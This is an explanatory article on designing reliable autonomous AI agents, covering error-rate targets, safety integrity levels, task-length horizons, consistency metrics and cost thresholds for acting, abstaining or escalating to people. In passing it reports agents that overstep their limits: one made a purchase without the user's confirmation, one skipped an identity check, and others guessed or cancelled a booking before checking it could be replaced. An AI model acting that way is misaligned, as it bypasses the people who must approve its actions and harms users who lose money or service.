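# Building reliability into autonomous systems: error-rate targets and rules for acting, abstaining and escalating

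## Reliability, autonomy and the choice to act, abstain or escalate

An autonomous system is a machine or program whose actions take effect without a person approving each one. A driverless car that brakes at a junction is autonomous, and so is an AI agent that works unattended. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can use software tools to send email, change database records or pay out money. A chatbot that drafts a letter is not autonomous, because the letter has no effect until a person reads and sends it.

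All autonomous systems make mistakes, and engineers have to keep those mistakes rare enough for the work at hand. Before every consequential step, the system can act, abstain or pass the decision to a person, and its reliability depends largely on that choice. Engineers can write explicit rules for making it. They can also set a limit on how often the system may fail and design the model, the surrounding software and the rules to meet that limit, rather than release a fairly good system and ask staff to monitor it.

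### Errors, reliability and safety

The word "error" has two meanings in this field. In dependability engineering, the study of computer systems that people have good reason to trust, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, a mistake in a line of code (fault) leaves a wrong total in memory (error), and a customer receives the wrong sum (failure). Many errors in this sense never cause a failure. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call any wrong output an error, and the "error rate" of an AI system counts these wrong outputs. For an agent that handles refunds, an error is a refund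 that breaks the shop's policy, a refusal of money the shop owes, or a payment of the wrong amount.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on systems engineering, which classically defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Average accuracy is less informative because it doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each get 60% of their tasks right. If one always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the others, its owner can identify the tasks it fails and stop assigning them to it. The owner of the second agent can't do this if it has a 60% chance of success on every task. The paper gives the example of an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice.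 Some customers in identical circumstances therefore get the wrong decision, whether or not the refund is due.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, so it depends on the consequences of failures as well as how often they happen. A driverless car that halts every few minutes in an empty car park is unreliable but fairly safe. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that have the same accuracy score because both are right 80% of the time, but one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

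Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be perfectly reliable, but argue that agents are nowhere near that point. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, while the overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and slight gains on open-ended assistant tasks. The evidence is narrow, since the customer-service benchmark had only 26 tasks after faulty ones were removed, and the weights in the overall score are a matter of judgement. It is still enough to show that reliability can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

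The same paper raises a harder objection to its own argument. The classical definition of reliability requires an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions. A general-purpose agent has none of these, because it may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. The problem is much smaller for an agent with a narrow job. A shop, for example, can judge each refund decision against its written policy and use its log of past requests to estimate what future ones will look like.

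### Acting, abstaining and escalating

A system acts when it carries out an action, abstains when it declines or pauses the action, and escalates when it passes the decision to a person.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robots, distinguishes acting from abstaining by whether the robot holds back. In one example, a robot is told to move a bowl, but not which bowl or where to. It abstains if it asks which bowl, and acts if it announces that it will grasp the nearest one and move it to the tray. A robot that lists the limits of what it can see but then offers a plan to finish the job anyway also counts as acting.

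Escalating means abstaining and passing the decision to someone else. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, the agent suspends the action, explains why it stopped and transfers the decision to a human overseer. It does this when a rule forbids the action outright, when the action could not be undone, or when it is unsure whether it has permission. Its message must contain the intended action, the rule that stopped it and its reasoning about whether the action was permissible.

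An abstention stops the action unless something changes, such as the user supplying a missing detail, while an escalation requires a person to be available to decide. Not all writers separate the two this way. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) treats abstention as a structured pause that blocks the next step, identifies what is missing, and leads to a question for the user, one limited check, or a handoff to a person. Escalation is then one possible result of abstaining. Separating the two is more useful for planning staffing, because only escalation creates work for a reviewer.

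Research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, gives two reasons for a system not to act. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls them ambiguity and novelty. A photograph of a cracked cup is ambiguous because it may fit damage in the post and damage at home equally well. More training examples won't settle which it was, because the photograph does not contain the answer. A request is novel when the training data contains nothing of its kind, so the model has no basis for extrapolating to it. Agents also have reasons not to act that classifiers lack. The model may be confident about what the customer wants but not have an order number or the authority to pay.

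Timing also matters, which it did not for programs that only produce answers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent program told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, so although they reported the problem accurately, the traveller was left without a flight.

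Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents can tell when to act and when to abstain. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the surroundings, which turns a task the agent should carry out into one it should not. An agent earns credit for a pair only by getting both right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random between acting and refusing scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models reached 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at the tasks themselves, so an agent can be very good at its work and still poor at noticing when it should not act. Each model attempted each task only once, so the study did not measure consistency.

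### Origins

The idea of getting dependable results from undependable parts is older than the electronic computer. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that independent computers (who were then people) do the same calculation, ideally by different methods. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace the history from Lardner to John von Neumann, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon, who developed theories of how redundant components could mask one another's faults. The practice of calculating failure rates came from work on weapons, aircraft and reactors. Rausand and Haugen (2020), in *History of Risk Assessment*, credit Robert Lusser and Eric Pieruschka, two German mathematicians of the Second World War, with the formula for the reliability of components in series. They credit Bell Telephone Laboratories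 with introducing the fault tree in 1962, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. NASA and the aircraft manufacturers developed the method further. In 1972 Norman Rasmussen of MIT proposed to estimate the risk of a reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of many chains of component failures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. His 1975 report was criticized so harshly that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission disavowed its executive summary. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the work recovered its reputation only after a major reactor accident.

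Statisticians studied the problem through machines that may decline to answer. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a design for a device to read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). The machine had one channel for each character and one for rejection. Chow penalised a misreading more heavily than a rejection because undetected errors were the most serious concern in the design. In a second paper, in 1970, Chow worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. The first rejections remove many errors and later ones remove progressively fewer, and Chow observed that removing the last errors generally takes excessive rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues date the study of models with a reject option from 1970.

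### Two ways to reach a low error rate

One way is to have a person check the system's work and catch its mistakes. This is the usual default because it is quick to set up and nobody has to know beforehand what the error rate is or which cases go wrong. A competent reviewer may also spot a kind of mistake that the designers never thought of, and somebody remains answerable for the result. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this kind of review. Programmers look at suggestions before they take effect, so a bad one is merely annoying. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

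The way developers test agents also encourages them to guess rather than abstain or ask. Most benchmarks give credit for finished tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that database tasks in AgentBench, a widely used test, check only the final state of the table, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that looks it up. They also cite an observation that tests of web agents give a score of zero both for abstaining and for leaking a user's credit card. Under such scoring, guessing never scores lower than asking. Developers who tune agents to these scores will get agents that carry on when unsure, and whoever is watching will have to stop them.

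Supervising an autonomous system gets harder as it acts faster. A surprised passenger needs more than a second to understand what is happening, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in that second. Supervision also gets harder as the number of decisions grows, because each one needs someone's attention. Irreversible actions are the worst case, because a reviewer who reads in the log an hour later that the agent deleted a record may be unable to restore it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add two complications peculiar to agents. Every step after an unverified assumption builds on it, and the agent usually doesn't record that it assumed anything, so a person who sees only the outcome has little information with which to judge it.

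If a person must approve every action beforehand, the system is no longer autonomous and most of the savings disappear, but reviewing actions afterwards is too late to stop a payment. An approval step also protects the user only if the system cannot bypass it. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

The other way is to design the system to meet the target error rate. Avižienis and colleagues sort the methods for doing this into four groups, which apply to a refund agent with little adaptation. Fault prevention keeps defects out, for instance by writing a policy with no contradictory clauses. Fault tolerance stops a defect from causing a failure, for instance by having a separate program compare the refund amount with the original order before any payment goes out. Fault removal is testing and repair. Fault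 forecasting estimates how many defects remain and what they are likely to do. The rules for acting, abstaining and escalating belong mainly to fault tolerance, because the model still gets some requests wrong but the rules stop those errors from becoming payments.

People still have a role in a system of this kind, but their job changes. A backstop reviewer looks for occasional mistakes in a stream of mostly correct decisions, whereas a person who receives an escalation gets a particular case and the reason it was escalated. The designers know roughly how many such cases to expect and can include the reviewers' own mistakes when calculating the error rate. This requires a great deal of measurement before launch, and the calculated rate holds only while conditions stay the same. The rules will also miss kinds of mistakes that nobody anticipated, which is one reason why Rabanser and colleagues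 want reliability testing to complement human oversight, not replace it.

### The refund agent

For example, a hypothetical online shop has an agent that decides 10,000 refund requests a day. Most requests are routine, some are awkward, and a few are of a kind that the agent gets wrong more often than right.

| Group | Requests a day | Accuracy | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 99% | 80 |
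| Awkward | 1,500 | 90% | 150 |
| Hard | 500 | 46% | 270 |
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |

The average of 95% does not describe any of the groups. It also does not show that the hard requests, which are one in twenty of the total, produce more than half of the errors.

Suppose the shop wants fewer than 10 errors a day, or under one in a thousand. If it relies on people to catch the agent's errors, they have to read every request. At one minute per request, that takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Together they must catch more than 98% of the errors, while 19 of every 20 decisions they review are fine.

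Escalation looks far more efficient at first, but its returns diminish, as in Chow's pattern. Handing the 500 hard requests to people leaves the agent with 230 errors, a reduction of 54 for every hundred requests handed over. Handing over the 1,500 awkward ones as well leaves it with 80, a reduction of 10 per hundred. Handing over routine requests would remove only one error per hundred. People now decide 2,000 requests a day, and the shop is still at eight times its limit, before counting any mistakes those people make.

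Even that calculation assumes that the agent can tell which group a request belongs to, which the table does not establish. The remaining 80 errors are among requests that the agent gets right 99% of the time, and that accuracy would have to rise above 99.875%. How could the agent reach that level, and how many days of correct refunds would the shop have to see before believing it had?

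## What a reliability target states

"Fewer than 10 errors a day" is a sensible aim for the refund agent, but it is too vague to test the agent against. It doesn't specify whether a refund that is one cent short counts as an error, which kinds of request the limit covers, or whether the limit stays at 10 when the shop gets 20,000 requests a day. It also gives a wrongly refused $5 refund the same weight as a $5,000 payment to a fraudster.

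A usable target must specify the event that counts as a failure, the unit (per task or per hour), the operating domain and the severity of the failures it limits. The shop's target might read: "For emailed requests about orders under $500, the agent departs from the written refund policy in fewer than one request in 1,000, and pays more than $100 that the shop doesn't owe in fewer than one in 100,000."

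Defining a failure takes care. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller had volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so the agent passes a test of outcomes but fails a test of rule-following. The second result is more useful here, because a thief who guessed a booking reference could get in the same way.

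The unit determines how many errors the target allows when the workload changes. One error in 1,000 requests is 10 a day at the shop's present volume. If the volume doubles, the agent can make 19 errors a day and still meet the per-request limit. A rate per task suits work that arrives as separate jobs, while a rate per hour suits a system that can cause harm at any moment it is running, such as a driverless car.

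### Integrity levels and aviation limits

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Functions that guard against worse consequences generally need a higher level. The standard states the reliability target in one unit for functions the plant needs at most once a year and in another for functions it needs more often or all the time.

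| Level | Needed once a year or less: probability of failing when called on | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Using the wrong column makes a level easy to misread. The refund agent gets 10,000 requests a day, so the hourly limits would apply, even though one error in 1,000 matches the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the per-demand column. Ten errors a day is about 0.4 an hour, some 40,000 times the most that SIL 1 allows. The shop has no reason to aim for SIL 1, because a wrong refund is not a dangerous failure in the standard's sense. An error by an agent in charge of the pressure valve could be.

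For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit for each class of severity in its Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. "Major" failure conditions may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, "hazardous" ones once in 10 million, and "catastrophic" ones, which usually destroy the aircraft and kill many people, once in a billion (10⁻⁹ per flight hour). Regulators derived the last figure from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them. *New Paper*, a summary for general readers of research by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives the target as one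 catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but that is the limit for each failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is about 100 times higher.

Engineers calculate these probabilities mainly for hardware, which breaks at random. A software defect is present from the start and causes a failure whenever a triggering input arrives, so for software both regimes instead require stricter development and testing as the consequences of failure get worse. An AI model's mistakes are more like software defects than random hardware failures. A developer who adopts a figure such as 10⁻⁹ from aviation therefore still needs a method for showing that an AI agent meets it.

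### Long tasks

An agent's task is usually a chain of steps, and a small error rate per step becomes a large one per task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 69-step task succeeds about half the time (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50).

Engineers can also work backwards from the error rate allowed for a whole task to the rate allowed per step. When errors are rare, the rate per step is roughly the rate for the task divided by the number of steps. To have a 99% chance of finishing a million steps without an error, an agent can average only about one error per 100 million steps. If a routine refund takes five steps (read the request, find the order, check the policy, work out the amount, pay), the refund agent's present accuracy of 99% corresponds to about one bad step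 in 500. To reach the 99.875% that the shop needs, it can make only about one in 4,000.

Real steps are rarely independent. When errors cluster in particular tasks, an agent does better on long tasks than pⁿ suggests. In an extreme case, an agent gets every step wrong in 1% of its tasks and every step right in the rest. Its average is 99% per step, but it completes 99% of its 69-step tasks instead of the half that pⁿ predicts. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes also does better than pⁿ suggests, because a bad step no longer ruins the task.

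Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate of later steps in models that answer without reasoning first. Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate up to turn 100 when it reasoned before answering. The added errors matter only in tasks where the agent could still have recovered from the first mistake, because each further mistake makes recovery less likely. Telling a model to reconsider does not reliably help, since it can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

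### Task length at different success rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It collects mainly software tasks, records or estimates how long skilled people need for each one, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than a person needs.

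METR's evaluation, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. With a constant error rate per step, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. It was shorter probably because some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on how they are estimated. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a ratio of five in METR's original work. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' performance to estimate how long tasks take humans, found horizons of about two hours at 50% and 40 minutes at 80%, a ratio of three.

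METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Nobody has measured whether the curve with a ratio of five continues that far, but if it does, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or 40 seconds for GPT-5.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR was running out of sufficiently long tasks. In November 2026 METR released new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's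 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Faisal gives no success rate for the week-long tasks. If "week-long" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a ratio of five between the 50% and 80% horizons would put the 80% horizon at eight hours and the 99% horizon at about 12 minutes. The growth rate is better established than the horizon lengths. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less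 than 10% in every variation.

The operating domain can matter even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. Faisal reports those internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's benchmark figures are estimated from a general index of capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful. A gap in this direction is still plausible, because METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and found that agents did worse on messier ones. A success rate measured on tidy software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how reliably an agent would work at a refund desk.

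### Success once and success every time

GPT-5's failures were predictable on some tasks but not on others. METR found that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Pass@k and pass^k together show how much an agent's results vary between tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For independent tries with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 60% on both measures for any k, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on each try at every task has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%.

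Pass@k is a fair measure when something can easily pick out the successful attempt, as a proof checker does in mathematics. It is misleading when every attempt by an agent takes effect, because a shop can't pay a refund five times and keep only the correct payment. Pass^k is the relevant measure for that kind of work, and an agent with an excellent pass@k can still do badly on it.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

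Rabanser and colleagues built a wider set of measures around four dimensions that recur in safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness means performance holds up when conditions change, and predictability means the agent's confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. They split the four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

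| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Choice of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often they use each action (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
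| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the wording of the instruction changes |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, across bands of confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
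| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the violations, in tasks that had any |

Outcome consistency measures how often an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether that result is right or wrong. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used for predictability. Safety is reported separately, as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

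The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so they used the other 26. They ran each task five times, with the setting for random variation at zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each instruction five times, gave tool calls a 20% chance of failing and changed the data formats. After each task they asked the agents for their confidence, and they used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

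Calibration and compliance with rules improved clearly in recent models. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench, which is a problem for a refund desk. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. Discrimination, which matters most for deciding what to escalate, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

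With so few τ-bench tasks, each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score. Five runs is also a small number, so luck makes some tasks look consistent. A model with a 50% chance of success on each task should score 0 for outcome consistency, but it averages 0.2 over five runs. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose. Calibration also looked better, because agents that were confident and right were no longer marked wrong because of an incorrect answer key. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain why it was low.

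Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, partly check these results on three other benchmarks, covering software repair, data transformation and the use of software functions. They also found that high accuracy often hides inconsistent behaviour, which suggests that the central finding is not peculiar to GAIA and τ-bench. Their robustness results differ, however. Their agents coped with reworded instructions but broke down when the structure of the task changed, for example when it included decoy functions. These changes were often more drastic than reordering data fields, which may explain the difference. Either way, a robustness score applies only to the kinds of change tested.

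When accuracy is very high, measuring outcome consistency separately adds little. An agent with average accuracy A can't score below (2A − 1)² on consistency. At 60% accuracy that minimum is 0.04, so accuracy tells us almost nothing about consistency, but the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.996 at 99.9%. Severity must still be measured separately, because the one failure in 1,000 may be the deletion of a database. So must performance under changed conditions, since 99.9% accuracy on the original wording doesn't guarantee 99.9% when customers phrase their requests differently.

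### The case for three to five nines

Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability stops being an issue for high-stakes autonomous work at three to five nines of accuracy, or 99.9% to 99.999%. In March 2026, some of the same researchers told the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that no current agent comes close (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*). They recommend thresholds that fit the deployment, with stricter ones for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant.

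The range is a judgement rather than a calculation from the cost of errors, but it is reasonable for the refund agent. At 10,000 requests a day, two nines would mean 100 errors a day, three nines 10, and five nines one error every ten days. A service with a thousand times as many requests would still make 100 errors a day at five nines, so the number of nines is not enough without the request volume and the severity of the errors.

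They also doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each further nine to be about as hard as the one before. Even so, progress need not be slow. If the error rate per step is constant, doubling a model's time horizon roughly halves its failure rate on a short task of fixed length. One more nine, a tenfold reduction in failures, then takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, although it has not measured them. However, the low consistency scores suggest that some kinds of failure decline much more slowly than the horizon grows.

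The existing benchmarks are too small to show whether an agent has reached 99.9% accuracy. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, in which such an agent would fail 0.13 times on average. It would probably get a perfect score, but an agent with 99% accuracy would also get one about a quarter of the time.

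## The cost rule for acting, abstaining or escalating

A reliability target limits how often the refund agent may fail, but the agent also needs a rule for handling each request. An agent with a 90% chance of deciding a request correctly can go ahead and risk an expensive mistake, or pass the request to a person, whose time also costs money. The standard method is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over many such requests.

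### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision and c_l the labour cost of a review. Assume for now that a right decision costs nothing and that reviewers never make mistakes. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, because the agent is wrong with probability 1 − p. Escalating always costs c_l. The agent should therefore escalate when c_l < (1 − p)c_w, which rearranges to

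p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. If it costs 100 times as much, the threshold is 99%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimises expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate.

The rule is much older than language models. In Chow's 1970 paper, which Agrawala reprints, the machine rejects a character when its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. Rejected characters go to a second scan or to manual inspection. Chow showed that t is also the rate at which errors fall as rejections rise, so at the best threshold, the errors avoided by rejecting the last few characters would have cost as much as the rejections.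 When there are only two possible answers, rejection is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop $60 on average, including lost money and staff time, and a review costs $4. The threshold is then 1 − 4/60, or 0.933.

| Group | Accuracy | Acting, per request | Review, per request | Cheaper option | Cost a day |
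|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | $0.60 | $4 | Act | $4,800 |
| Awkward | 90% | $6.00 | $4 | Escalate | $6,000 |
| Hard | 46% | $32.40 | $4 | Escalate | $2,000 |

Following the rule costs $12,800 a day. Acting on everything would cost $30,000, and reviewing everything would cost $40,000.

The cheapest policy still misses the shop's target of fewer than 10 errors a day, because it leaves the 80 daily errors among the routine requests. Reviewing those requests would cost $32,000 and prevent only $4,800 worth of errors. The reviews would pay for themselves only if an error cost more than $400. To meet its target, the shop must either get a better agent or pay $400 for each further error it prevents.

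The agent doesn't need an exact value of p to follow the rule. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, only the side of the threshold matters, so the agent acts whether p is 0.95 or 0.99. A wrong estimate is expensive when it moves requests across the threshold. If the agent overestimates its accuracy by five percentage points, it rates the awkward requests 95% safe and acts on them, which raises the daily cost to $15,800. Overestimating by three points would add no cost, because 93% is still below the threshold. Underestimating can be much more expensive. If the agent underestimates its accuracy by six points, even the routine requests fall below the threshold, and the shop pays $40,000 to review everything.

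With errors of this kind, a single threshold may not be the best choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A shop whose agent is overconfident only about damaged goods could raise the threshold for those requests only.

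### Reviewers who make mistakes

If a reviewer errs with probability h, and the mistake costs as much as one by the agent, escalating costs c_l + h·c_w. The agent should then escalate when

p < 1 − c_l/c_w − h.

At h = 5%, the refund agent's threshold falls from 0.933 to 0.883. The agent has a 90% chance of being right on an awkward request, which is now above the threshold, so it should decide these requests itself. That policy costs $17,300 a day, compared with $18,800 if the shop escalates the awkward requests as well. Reviewing an awkward request costs $4 but saves only $3 on average, because it cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 5%.

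The cheaper policy results in 255 errors a day, compared with 180 when people also decide the awkward requests, so minimising cost and minimising errors again lead to different policies. Reviewing everything minimises neither cost nor errors. It costs $70,000 in total, and reviewers who err on 5% of 10,000 requests make 500 errors, as many as the agent would make alone.

The relevant h is the reviewers' error rate on the cases escalated to them. This may be well above their average, because a request that confuses the agent may confuse a person too. For the hard group, escalation is worthwhile until reviewers get more than 47% of those requests wrong.

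### Learning to defer

The refund calculation uses one accuracy figure per group, but both p and h vary from case to case. A reviewer may be excellent at spotting forged receipts and poor at judging whether a courier or a customer broke a vase. Learning to defer trains a model to make the comparison for each case, using examples of the reviewer's past decisions. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term and showed that Chow's kind of rejection is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every example.

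They illustrate the difference with a model that detects skin cancer. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under a fixed rejection cost it would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients. They had no data on real reviewers, so they simulated one with a second classifier that had extra information, and reversed 30% of its answers for one group (younger defendants or male patients). This made the reviewer less accurate overall than the model. The model that learned to defer passed the reviewer more cases from the group where the reviewer was reliable and fewer from the other. The best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone, so a reviewer who is worse on average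 can still be worth consulting on the cases they judge reliably.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when only errors count, the best rule is to defer whenever the model's chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. This is the fallible-reviewer formula with c_l set to zero, and they noted that a cost for consulting the expert is easy to add. To learn the rule, they added a "defer" output to a classifier. Training always rewarded probability on the correct label, but rewarded probability on "defer" only in examples that the expert got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training produces the best rule.

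A simpler method is to train the model first, estimate its confidence and the expert's separately, and give each case to whichever has the higher confidence. This wastes some of a limited model's capacity on cases that the expert will handle anyway. In an image-recognition test with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 70% accuracy and the simpler one 62%. With the full training set the gap was about one percentage point, and on a test with offensive tweets the two methods did about equally well.

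Accuracy alone is also not enough to compare the two methods. In a test using labels from real people, who were 95.2% accurate, joint training got 96.3% of images right and the simpler method 95.1%. But joint training sent 48% of the images to the expert, and the simpler method only 21%. At the shop's prices of $60 and $4, joint training would cost about $4.16 per image and the simpler method $3.77, so a gain in accuracy can cost more than it saves. Neither method was trained with those prices, and the test doesn't show which would cost less if both were.

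Later research extends learning-to-defer methods to settings with several experts and a budget (*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025)) and to experts who vary over time (*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026)). All these methods need data on reviewers' past decisions and on which of them were right. An organization that has never checked its reviewers' work would have to do that first.

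### Abstaining and waiting

Abstaining has a cost of its own, c_a. For the refund agent, this might be the cost of asking a customer to resubmit a request with a photograph, including some lost goodwill and the cost of deciding the request later. Escalation also has a waiting cost if no reviewer is free. If each hour of delay costs d and the wait is W hours, the three options cost:

- act: (1 − p)c_w
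- abstain: c_a
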